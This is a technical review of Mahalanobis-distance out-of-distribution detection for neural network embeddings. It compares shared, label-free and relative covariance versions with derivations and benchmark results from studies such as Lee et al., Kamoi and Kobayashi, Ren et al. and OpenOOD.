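Sampling error does not easily explain this pattern. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so if the Gaussian model holds, the shared covariance of embeddings with 512 to 768 dimensions is accurate to within a few percent in every direction. Yet the method helped most on ImageNet. Bolluyt and Comaniciu attribute the improvement to features that the pretrained model has but the new dataset hardly uses, which the plain distance magnifies into noise. If they are right, the small eigenvalues are estimated correctly, but the detector still does better without them. The study compares the method only with the plain Mahalanobis and Euclidean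 distances, so a well-chosen ridge term might have done as well.

Results on CLIP embeddings also update the 2022 comparison with Euclidean distance. The plain Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance had a higher AUROC than Euclidean distance in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. For CIFAR-10 with near-OOD inputs, Euclidean distance had scored nine points higher with ResNet-101, but with the original CLIP model its AUROC was 75.8%, compared with 91.4% for the Mahalanobis distance.

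## The case for one covariance shared by all classes

In 2018, Lee and colleagues chose a shared covariance mainly because the last layer of an ordinary classifier has exactly the form it would have if the embeddings of every class were Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. They took this as a reason to expect roughly Gaussian embeddings in any trained classifier, which would make the distance usable without retraining. Pooling the classes also makes a shared covariance much easier to estimate than a separate matrix for each class.

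### From Gaussian classes to a softmax classifier

The last layer gives each class a linear score, $w_c^\top z + b_c$. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities:

$$P(c\mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_k^\top z + b_k)}.$$

Now suppose that the embeddings of class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and that a share $\pi_c$ of all inputs belongs to that class. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given $z$ is proportional to $\pi_c \exp(-\tfrac12 D_c^2(z))$, where $D_c^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to $\mu_c$. Multiplying out the exponent gives

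$$-\tfrac12 D_c^2(z) = -\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The rest is a softmax classifier with

$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c.$$

If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic terms would differ between classes and so would not cancel, leaving class scores that are quadratic in $z$. A linear last layer therefore matches a Gaussian model only if the classes share a covariance.

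The term that cancels also makes the distance useful for detection. For example, if two equally common classes in one dimension have means at −1 and 1 and share a variance of 1, the softmax probability of the second class is $1/(1+e^{-2z})$. At $z = 10$, far from both classes, this probability is 0.999999998, but the squared distance to the nearer mean is 81, which would be extreme for a member of either class.

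### What the derivation leaves open

The derivation shows that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but the detector relies on the converse, that a softmax classifier's features follow such a distribution. Lee and colleagues write only that the features "might also follow" it.

The reverse is not always true. Let the embeddings of one class have density $e^{-z}$ for $z \ge 0$, and those of an equally common second class $2e^{-2z}$. The log of the ratio of the second density to the first is $\log 2 - z$, which is linear, so a softmax classifier can give exactly the right probabilities. But neither class is Gaussian, and their variances differ (1 and 1/4). More generally, class densities of the form $h(z)\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)$ lead to a softmax classifier for any shared factor $h(z)$. Classification depends only on ratios between class densities, in which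 $h$ cancels, but an OOD detector needs $h$ to tell whether an input is rare under all classes.

The number of dimensions makes the gap wider. With ten classes, the softmax probabilities depend on at most nine directions of the embedding. The ResNet that Lee and colleagues used has 512-dimensional embeddings, so the probabilities do not change along the other 503 directions. After whitening, each direction contributes equally to the average squared distance of an ID input, so about 98% of that average comes from directions that do not affect the classifier's output.

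Lee and colleagues supported the Gaussian assumption with a classification test. They assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, and this was about as accurate as the softmax classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The result shows that the class means and the shared covariance capture what separates the classes, but it is weak evidence that the embeddings are Gaussian. The same quadratic term cancels again when distances are compared under a single covariance, so the rule is a linear classifier and could work equally well with many other distributions.

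### The experiments of 2018

Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For OOD images they used other datasets from this group, along with TinyImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and LSUN (photographs of scenes). They compared their detector with softmax confidence (the highest class probability) and with ODIN, then the leading method. ODIN rescales the class scores and slightly alters the input before taking the highest probability.

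The table gives their results for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data and their detection rates converted to FPR95.

| Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.88 | 67.5 |
| ODIN | 96.65 | 13.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 93.92 | 45.5 |
| With input perturbation | 98.30 | 7.7 |
| With several layers combined | 98.37 | 8.6 |
| With both | 99.14 | 3.6 |

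The plain distance scored four points higher than softmax confidence but nearly three points lower than ODIN. It needed one of the two additions to overtake ODIN.

Input perturbation works as follows:

1. Find the class mean nearest to the image's embedding.
2. Compute how the distance to that mean would change with each pixel.
3. Shift every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction shortens the distance.
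4. Score the altered image.

The shift brings both ID and OOD images closer to a class, so it improves detection only if it brings ID images closer by more than OOD images.

For the second addition, Lee and colleagues computed class means and a shared covariance at several depths of the network, after averaging each feature over the image. The final score is a weighted sum of the distances at these depths. In the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, earlier layers often separated LSUN and TinyImageNet images from ID images better than the final embedding did.

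Both additions need tuning, and the main results come from detectors tuned on OOD images. For each pair of ID and OOD datasets, Lee and colleagues set aside 1,000 images to choose the size of the pixel shift and train the layer weights. Each detector was therefore tuned on images from the same OOD dataset it was tested on, and a deployed system would rarely have such images.

They also tried tuning without OOD images, using ID images altered to raise the classifier's error. In the table's setting, AUROC fell from 99.1% to 95.5%. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, again with SVHN as OOD data, it fell from 98.4% to 84.4%, and FPR95 rose from 8% to 58%. The detector still beat softmax confidence and ODIN tuned in the same way, but much of its advantage in these two cases had depended on tuning on OOD data.

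Later work mostly drops both additions, so the 2018 result relevant to today's standard detector is the plain distance's 93.92%, not the 99.14% reached with them.

### The statistical argument for pooling

A second argument for a shared covariance does not depend on any assumption about the classifier. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, explains that detectors use the same covariance for all classes because single classes typically have too few examples to avoid numerical problems. Pooling $C$ classes of $n$ embeddings each gives $Cn$ embeddings for estimating a single matrix, which reduces the expected squared sampling error by a factor of about $C$.

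The price is bias. The pooled estimate approaches the average of the class covariances, $\Sigma_W$, and if the covariance $\Sigma_c$ of some class differs from this average, more data will not remove the difference. Write $v/n$ for the expected squared error of a covariance estimated from one class. As an estimate of $\Sigma_c$, the pooled matrix is more accurate when

$$\|\Sigma_c-\Sigma_W\|^2 \;<\; \frac{v}{n}\left(1-\frac1C\right).$$

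For Gaussian data with a variance of about 1 in every direction, $v/n$ is close to $(d+1)/(n-1)$. For an ImageNet class with about 1,300 training images and 768-dimensional embeddings, this ratio is 0.59, and its square root is 0.77. The pooled estimate therefore has the smaller squared error until the class's variances typically differ from the shared ones by 77%, measured along the eigenvectors of the difference between the two covariances. This break-even difference is about 100% for CIFAR-100, with 500 images per class and 512 dimensions, and 30% for CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class.

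These figures make pooling look a little safer than it is. Like the Ledoit–Wolf method, they measure error in the covariance matrix, but the distance uses its inverse. They also compare pooling only with an unregularised class estimate, and shrinkage would reduce the error of that estimate. The advantage of pooling also declines as classes grow. With 50,000 embeddings per class in 768 dimensions, a typical difference of 12% is enough to make the class's own estimate more accurate.

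The bias makes the detector accept too many OOD inputs near narrow classes and reject too many members of wide ones. Suppose two equally large classes have variances of 1 and 4 along some direction, so the shared variance is 2.5. An OOD input three standard deviations from the narrow class's mean along that direction adds only 3.6 to the squared distance instead of 9, while members of the wide class add 1.6 on average instead of 1. How much this matters in practice depends on how similar the class covariances are in trained networks.

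Lee and colleagues also trained ResNets on fewer CIFAR-10 images and on images with partly random labels. Their detector continued to perform well, while softmax confidence and ODIN did not. This fits the pooling argument but doesn't show that pooling was the reason, because they didn't run the same test with separate class covariances.

A shared matrix also makes it easy to add classes. The Mahalanobis classifier can add a class without retraining the network, by computing the class mean and updating the covariance to $\frac{C}{C+1}\Sigma + \frac{1}{C+1}\Sigma_{C+1}$. One experiment started with half of the CIFAR-100 classes and added the rest one by one. On a combined measure of accuracy on old and new classes, the Mahalanobis classifier scored 40.0%, compared with 32.9% for Euclidean distance and 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained on the new classes.

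### Using the distances to all classes

The standard score keeps only the distance to the nearest class. *MahaVar*, a method that Donghwan Kim and Hyunsoo Yoon published in May 2026, keeps the shared covariance but also uses the distances to the other classes. Kim and Yoon observed that an ID input usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the rest, so its distances vary a lot between classes. For OOD inputs, the nearest class stands out less and the variance is lower. With high values meaning anomalous, their score is

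$$s(z) = \min_c D_c^2(z) \;-\; \alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_c\!\left[D_c^2(z)\right],$$

computed after scaling every embedding to length 1. For example, suppose that there are ten classes and that two inputs are both at a squared distance of 5 from their nearest class. The first has a squared distance of 25 to each of the other nine, the second only 10. The standard detector gives both inputs the same score. Their variances are 36 and 2.25, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the new scores are 3.2 and 4.9, and the second input counts as more anomalous.

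Kim and Yoon explain the pattern by neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It is a tendency of classifiers trained for a very long time, and it has four parts:

- The embeddings of each class contract towards their class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean and from one another.
- The weight vectors of the last layer align with the class means, measured from the overall mean.
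- The classifier's decision becomes equivalent to choosing the nearest class mean.

In the ideal case, an ID input has a squared distance of 0 to its own class and $K^2$ to each of the other $C-1$ classes. The variance of these squared distances is $(C-1)K^4/C^2$. Kim and Yoon prove that the variance stays near this value if ID embeddings remain within a small radius of their class means.

Complete collapse would break a Mahalanobis detector, because the within-class covariance would be zero and have no inverse. The detector relies on the within-class variation that remains when collapse is incomplete.

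They also show that, for centred embeddings of length 1 and class means of length $R$ arranged as in neural collapse, the variance of the squared Euclidean distances is exactly $4R^2\rho/(C-1)$. Here $\rho$ is the share of the embedding's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the class means. The variance is therefore high when an embedding lies mostly in the directions that separate the classes. In all 22 combinations of network and datasets where the embeddings had at least as many dimensions as there were classes, ID inputs had a higher average $\rho$ than OOD inputs.

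The theory does not fully account for the method. One theorem guarantees a higher variance for ID inputs only if the OOD embedding is nearly at right angles to every class mean. Kim and Yoon show that the nearest-class distance already ranks such inputs correctly. A stronger result covers all OOD inputs, but it assumes that ID embeddings lie entirely in the subspace of the class means, which they call an idealised limit. The proofs use Euclidean distances, but they state that a similar bound holds for Mahalanobis distances.

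### What the variance term adds in practice

Kim and Yoon tested the method on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in percent. The ImageNet results are averages over five OOD datasets and three networks: a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B. The CIFAR results are for a ResNet-18 and six OOD datasets.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
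| Softmax confidence | 80.8 / 66.4 | 78.7 / 79.9 | 89.9 / 51.3 |
| Shared covariance, plain | 80.2 / 62.9 | 66.9 / 90.7 | 88.1 / 66.5 |
| Shared covariance, embeddings scaled to length 1 | 87.8 / 47.4 | 82.8 / 70.3 | 90.8 / 49.6 |
| *MahaVar* | 88.6 / 44.7 | 83.8 / 68.0 | 91.1 / 45.6 |

The variance term adds at most about one point of AUROC to a detector that already scales the embeddings. Without scaling, it raises the ImageNet average from 80.2% to 86.8%. Variance alone is a poor score, with an AUROC of 59.9%, because an input can be far from every class and still have very unequal distances.

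The gain also depends on the network. It was 1.2 points for ResNet-50 and Swin-B but only 0.3 for ViT-B. Kim and Yoon had expected a smaller gain for ViT-B because a thousand class means need at least 999 dimensions to be equally far apart, and ViT-B has 768. On ResNet-50, SCALE, which rescales the network's activations, was still better, with 90.4% against 88.2%, but it did badly on both transformers.

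For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the variance term worsened detection of SVHN images. AUROC fell from 90.2% to 85.2%, and FPR95 rose from 60% to 84%. As in 2018, the researchers tuned the method on OOD images, choosing $\alpha$ on a separate validation set. For ImageNet, those images came from the same source as one of the five test datasets. A ratio-based version without $\alpha$ reached 88.4% on ResNet-50, slightly more than the tuned version, so the gain on that network does not depend on tuning.

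### Where the plain score stands now

In the table above, the plain distance with a shared covariance has a lower average AUROC than softmax confidence on all three ID datasets, contrary to one result from 2018. The ImageNet results differed widely between networks. The plain distance scored 66.5% on ResNet-50, compared with 81.6% for softmax confidence, but it scored six to seven points higher than softmax confidence on the two transformers.

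A broader comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), also finds that the network matters. It tested 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer fine-tuned after pretraining. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. The study ranked the scores by measures that average over all thresholds, then used statistical tests to find the group of scores not significantly different from the best.

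The plain Mahalanobis distance rarely belonged to that group. On VGG-13, simple functions of the class scores did best for near-OOD inputs. For far-OOD inputs, the best scores were mostly based on the angle to class means, the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries or the nearest training examples. On the transformer, many of the best scores measured how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to that part of the embedding too, but it also depends on the part along the main directions. On the convolutional networks, projecting embeddings onto the main directions before scoring improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. Dropping low-variance directions also helped in CLIP models.

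Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also measured neural collapse. The VGG-13 networks were close to it, but the fine-tuned transformers were not. The ranking of the scores varied with the degree of collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that collapse often occurs on training data but not on test data. This matters for *MahaVar* because its guarantee assumes that new ID inputs also stay close to their class means.

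None of these comparisons involves an adversary, and deliberate perturbations of the input can defeat such scores, as Fort demonstrated.

The Mahalanobis distance on embeddings scaled to length 1 beat the plain version in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it rarely reached the top group on these smaller datasets. On ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, while the plain version was best in 6%. Both versions use one covariance shared by all classes. None of the 22 scores was a Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each class, so the plain version's weak results are not evidence that classes need separate covariances.

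## The case for a covariance that ignores class labels

Both arguments for a shared covariance assume that a detector should measure how far an input lies from each class. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, disputed this. In their tests, a single Gaussian fitted to all the training embeddings without labels detected OOD inputs about as well as the standard detector. They concluded that the Mahalanobis distance detects OOD inputs mainly by using directions of the embedding space that are of little use for classification.

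Kamoi and Kobayashi began by questioning the shared covariance. A softmax classifier takes the inner product of an embedding with each class's weight vector, so its decision depends largely on the angle between them. In a network trained on handwritten digits with two-dimensional embeddings, the classes spread out from the centre like spokes, and no single ellipse fits them all. A detector with a shared covariance should therefore do badly in two dimensions. Since it does well with hundreds of dimensions, Kamoi and Kobayashi looked for the explanation in the extra dimensions.

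### The test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Kamoi and Kobayashi used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 512-dimensional embeddings, and SVHN as the OOD data. They sorted the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix by variance and computed the distance using only some of them, which they call a partial Mahalanobis distance. For the shared covariance, the first nine eigenvectors account for about 70% of the variance. The table gives AUROC in percent.

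| Covariance and distance | All 512 directions | Directions 10–512 | Directions 1–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, to the nearest class mean | 93.92 | 94.05 | 88.09 |
| Total, to the overall mean | 93.92 | 93.94 | not reported |

Leaving out the nine directions with the most variance did not reduce the score. Using only those nine scored slightly worse than Euclidean distance, which reached 89.33%. The SVHN embeddings varied more than the CIFAR-10 embeddings even along directions in which the training data hardly vary, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences along those directions.

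A second experiment tested which directions of the same network's embeddings are useful for classification. A logistic regression on all the directions of the total covariance classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and one on only the first nine did equally well. Directions 10 to 512, which were sufficient for detection, were almost useless for telling the classes apart, with an accuracy of 20.5% compared with 10% for guessing.

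The two versions also performed almost equally with the 2018 additions, input perturbation and a weighted combination of layers. Across 18 pairs of network and OOD dataset, their AUROCs differed by at most 0.8 points when both were tuned on images from the OOD dataset used for testing. Tuning on a different OOD dataset produced large gaps in both directions. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tuned on LSUN, the AUROC for detecting SVHN was 97.9% with class means and 78.8% without them. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, it was 43.4% with class means and 76.7% without them. These gaps may come from layer weights that transfer badly, so they are weak evidence about the covariance itself.

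If the distance makes little use of the information the classifier uses to predict classes, adding a score based on class probabilities should improve detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore combined the label-free distance with ODIN. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, ODIN had an AUROC of 81.1%, the distance 88.1% and the combination 96.9%. The combination improved detection in most cases, but with the CIFAR-100 ResNet it lowered the AUROC on LSUN from 76.7% to 56.4%.

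### Why the two scores nearly agree

Kamoi and Kobayashi presented the agreement between the two distances as an experimental finding, but much of it follows from algebra. Whiten the embeddings with the shared covariance, measuring everything from the overall mean:

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1/2}(z-\mu_0), \qquad m_c = \Sigma_W^{-1/2}(\mu_c-\mu_0).$$

After this step the shared covariance is the identity matrix $I$. Because $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B$, the total covariance becomes

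$$I + B, \qquad B = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{N_c}{N}\,m_c m_c^\top.$$

The matrix $B$ describes only the spread of the whitened class means. These means span at most $C-1$ dimensions, since their weighted sum is zero. Now split the embedding into $w = p + q$, where $p$ lies in the span of the class means and $q$ is perpendicular to it. $B$ has no effect on $q$, so the two squared distances are

$$D_c^2 = \|p-m_c\|^2 + \|q\|^2, \qquad D_0^2 = p^\top(I+B)^{-1}p + \|q\|^2.$$

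Both squared distances include the term $\|q\|^2$. With ten classes and 512 dimensions, $q$ has at least 503 dimensions. If $c$ is the input's own class, each squared distance averages 512 over the training data, and $\|q\|^2$ contributes at least 503 of that. If the classes are Gaussian and their means are equally far apart, the two distances have a correlation of at least 0.98 over in-distribution inputs.

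The identity holds for any embeddings, Gaussian or not. It explains why the two distances rank most inputs alike, but it doesn't guarantee that either one detects OOD inputs. Both detect them well only if those inputs have an unusually large $\|q\|^2$. SVHN images evidently do in this network, but if an OOD dataset differed from CIFAR-10 only within the span of the class means, the two scores could disagree completely, as they did in the empty gap between two classes in the earlier two-dimensional example.

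The experiment sorted directions by variance, whereas $q$ contains the directions along which the class means do not differ, whatever their variance. Directions 10 to 512 are therefore also not quite the directions in $q$. A direction with very little variance within classes can still separate them well if their means differ along it. For this network's total covariance, the two sets nearly coincide, because the nine directions with the most variance were enough for full classification accuracy. They may differ elsewhere, so a direction with low variance is not necessarily useless for classification.

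### When there are more classes than dimensions

The means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can span up to 999 dimensions. In a vision transformer with 768-dimensional embeddings, they may therefore span the whole space, leaving nothing in $q$. The algebra then no longer guarantees that the two distances agree.

The two distances can still agree approximately. Along axes that make $B$ diagonal, each diagonal entry $\tau$ is the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. The total variance along such an axis is $1+\tau$, so using the total covariance divides the squared displacement from the overall mean by $1+\tau$. This hardly changes the displacement's weight when $\tau = 0.1$, but reduces it to a tenth when $\tau = 9$. How closely the distances agree on ImageNet therefore depends on how many axes have a small $\tau$.

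*WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides a test on ImageNet of how much detection depends on these axes. The method whitens the embeddings with the shared covariance and separates the axes with the largest $\tau$ from the rest. It measures the distance to the nearest class mean along the first group and the distance to the overall mean along the others. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048-dimensional embeddings, the first group has 1,000 axes, enough to cover the class means, so the second distance is essentially $\|q\|$. For a vision transformer, the first group has 500 of the 768 axes. The table gives the average AUROC in percent over six OOD datasets.

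| Score | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Axes with small $\tau$ only | 86.56 | 93.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance, shared covariance | 86.64 | 94.27 |
| Weighted sum of both distances | 87.23 | 94.44 |

On ResNet-50, the axes that do not separate the classes did almost as well alone, on average, as the full distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding therefore extends well beyond ten classes, at least for this network and these datasets. But the results varied by dataset. By FPR95, the class-separating axes did better on SUN and Places, which contain scenes, and on iNaturalist, which contains plants and animals. The other axes did better on Textures, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O.

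ImageNet-O contains images chosen because an ImageNet classifier confidently assigns them to a class, so class information should help little in detecting them. With ResNet-50, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 53.1% on these images, compared with 75.7% for the Mahalanobis distance.

Chen and colleagues also compared the small-$\tau$ axes with the low-variance directions that an earlier method uses. The small-$\tau$ axes gave a higher AUROC, by 2.6 points on ResNet-50 and 1.3 on the transformer. This supports treating small $\tau$ and low variance as separate properties, but the earlier method also measures distance without whitening, which may explain part of the difference.

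### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues arrived at nearly the opposite recommendation in 2021. In the notation above, their relative distance is

$$s(z) = \min_c\left[D_c^2(z) - D_0^2(z)\right].$$

The idea came from earlier work on generative models, whose raw densities can fail to identify OOD inputs. That work used a second model of the general background as a reference and took the ratio of the two densities as the score. With Gaussians, the log of this ratio is the difference of the two squared distances, apart from constants that don't change the ranking. The score has no parameter to tune.

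Substituting the two expressions derived above gives

$$D_c^2 - D_0^2 = \|p-m_c\|^2 - p^\top(I+B)^{-1}p.$$

The term $\|q\|^2$ cancels exactly. With ten classes and 512 dimensions, the relative distance depends on at most nine directions and discards the rest. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's network, almost all the information useful for detecting SVHN was in the discarded directions.

When the class means fill the whole space, nothing cancels exactly, but a weaker form of the same effect remains. Along an axis with ratio $\tau$, an embedding with coordinate $w$ and a class mean with coordinate $m$ contribute

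$$(w-m)^2 - \frac{w^2}{1+\tau} = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,w^2 - 2wm + m^2.$$

The weight on the squared displacement $w^2$ is the between-class share of the total variance along that axis. The table compares this weight with those in the other two distances.

| $\tau$ | Shared | Total | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

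The shared-covariance distance is thus the sum of the total distance, which depends mainly on the axes that do not separate the classes, and the relative distance, which depends mainly on the axes that do.

The relative distance is closely linked to the linear classifier derived from Gaussian classes in the previous section. The part $p$ is determined by the products $m_c^\top w = (\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$, which are that classifier's class scores up to constants. The relative distance therefore contains no information about an embedding that the class scores lack, but it uses them differently from softmax confidence. In the one-dimensional example with class means at −1 and 1 and a shared variance of 1, the point at 10 had a softmax probability of almost exactly 1. Its relative distance is $81 - 100/2 = 31$, compared with −0.5 at the nearer class mean, so the relative distance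 still flags it as out-of-distribution.

### Why the plain distance fails on near-OOD inputs

Ren and colleagues attribute the failure to noise from directions in which ID and OOD inputs do not differ. They illustrate this with two Gaussian classes in 1,024 dimensions. Along the first dimension, the class means are −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the OOD inputs are centred at −3 and 3. In the other 1,023 dimensions, all inputs follow the same distribution. The first dimension alone easily separates ID from OOD inputs, yet the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 83.13%.

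The figure agrees with a direct calculation. The OOD inputs lie eight standard deviations from the nearer class mean, which adds 64 to their squared distance. Ordinary variation over 1,024 dimensions gives the squared distances a standard deviation of about 45, so the ID and OOD scores overlap and the expected AUROC is about 83%. The relative distance removes this variation. It averages about 0 for ID inputs and 55 for OOD inputs, and its AUROC in the simulation was 100%.

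A trained network showed a similar pattern. Ren and colleagues computed how much each eigenvector direction contributed to the distance for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD data. OOD inputs had clearly larger contributions than ID inputs in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, ID and OOD inputs had similar averages, but together those directions made up a large part of the score. Subtracting the total distance almost eliminated their contribution and raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%.

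They also tried the partial distance on this task. Its AUROC peaked at 79.7% with the first 76 directions and declined as more were added. Leaving out the first directions instead, which had not hurt detection in the SVHN test, made it worse here. The total covariance alone had an AUROC of 52.9%, barely above chance. When the two datasets swapped roles, it reached 83.8%, compared with 88.5% for the shared covariance. The class means therefore matter a great deal for these near-OOD inputs.

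The next table lists selected AUROCs in percent. The genomics task is to recognise DNA sequences from bacteria outside ten known classes, and CLINC is a set of chatbot requests. ViT is a vision transformer, and BERT is a language model. A network that is only pretrained has no class probabilities for the ID classes, so the table omits softmax confidence for such networks.

| Network | ID data | OOD data | Shared | Relative | Softmax |
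|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Trained from scratch | Genomics | Other bacteria | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| ViT, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| CLIP, pretrained only | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.6 | 91.2 | – |
| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC | Other requests | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
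| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | Other requests | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Genomics | Other bacteria | 55.9 | 72.0 | 72.0 |

Without fine-tuning, the relative distance outperformed the plain distance in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 16.5 points. After fine-tuning, most of the advantage disappeared except on genomics, and the plain distance was slightly ahead on several tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that do not help distinguish ID from OOD inputs, so the subtraction has less to correct. They also replaced the Gaussians with normalising flows, which are more flexible density models. Subtracting the background density then raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 76.1% to 78.3%, so the benefit does not depend entirely on Gaussian fits.

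On genomics, the plain distance was also unstable during training. Its AUROC reached 66.2% after 50,000 steps but fell to 53.1% by step 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy. If the relative distance depends on class scores, that would explain this improvement and why its results are similar to those of softmax confidence in much of the table.

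### Near-OOD and far-OOD inputs on larger benchmarks

The derivation suggests that the relative distance should do better on near-OOD inputs and the plain distance on far-OOD inputs. Near-OOD inputs share most general features with the training data, so $\|q\|^2$ should mainly add noise, whereas far-OOD inputs should also differ in $q$. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) confirms only one of these two predictions. The table gives AUROC in percent for networks trained on each ID dataset, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the others.

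| ID data | Near-OOD, plain | Near-OOD, relative | Far-OOD, plain | Far-OOD, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.7 | 80.2 | 69.4 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.9 | 82.6 | 74.7 | 88.1 |
| ImageNet | 55.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 86.4 |

The relative distance performed best in every comparison, including on far-OOD inputs. On near-OOD inputs, it came within two points of softmax confidence on all four datasets, as expected of a score that depends only on class scores.

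The far-OOD result may occur because embeddings in these convolutional networks vary a lot in length. A long ID embedding can have a large $\|q\|^2$ and therefore look anomalous. Subtraction removes this error, and scaling every embedding to length 1 also removes it while keeping the information in $q$. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports both distances after such scaling on ImageNet, again as AUROC in percent.

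| Network | Near-OOD, plain | Near-OOD, relative | Far-OOD, plain | Far-OOD, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 95.1 | 85.2 |
| Swin-T | 78.9 | 79.7 | 93.7 | 92.4 |

With length no longer a factor, all three networks show the predicted division. The relative distance is slightly better for near-OOD inputs, and the plain distance is better for far-OOD inputs. The differences are around a point or less on the two transformers, but on ResNet-50 discarding $q$ lowers performance on far-OOD inputs by ten points.

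Results depend on the network's training as well as its architecture. *Don't Replace, Complement* reports an average far-OOD AUROC of 74.1% for the plain distance without scaling on ResNet-50, over iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Chen and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 average 92.8% on the same three datasets. Different weights or a different implementation must account for most of that gap, so a single ResNet-50 result is a poor guide to how well the method works.

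Medical images show more clearly what subtraction can lose. In one test from *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, the plain distance had a far-OOD AUROC of 90.9% and the relative distance only 60.7%. A residual score, which measures the part of an embedding outside the main directions of variation, reached 92.4%. This is the pattern Kamoi and Kobayashi described. A classifier with few classes is especially prone to this loss, because the relative distance keeps at most $C-1$ directions. Even on near-OOD inputs, the relative distance did worse in this test, at 52.2% compared with 63.2% for the plain distance.

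### Low-variance directions in newer networks

Kamoi and Kobayashi's evidence comes from convolutional networks trained on small images. Janiak and colleagues, in a paper revised in 2026, examined the directions one by one in much larger pretrained models, with ImageNet as the ID data. For each eigenvector they computed the average contribution to the squared distance for OOD inputs and subtracted the average for ID inputs:

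$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\!\left[\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\!\left[\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}\right].$$

A positive $S_i$ means that OOD inputs lie further out along direction $i$. FPR95 was then measured for the shared, total and relative versions of the distance while directions were added one at a time, once from the highest variance downwards and once from the lowest upwards.

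The best set of directions varied by model. Some networks reached their best FPR95 with relatively few directions, while others needed almost all of them. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, did best with only the lower-variance half of the directions. This matches the pattern from 2020, but that pattern was not general, since Bolluyt and Comaniciu had improved detection on CLIP embeddings by dropping low-variance directions.

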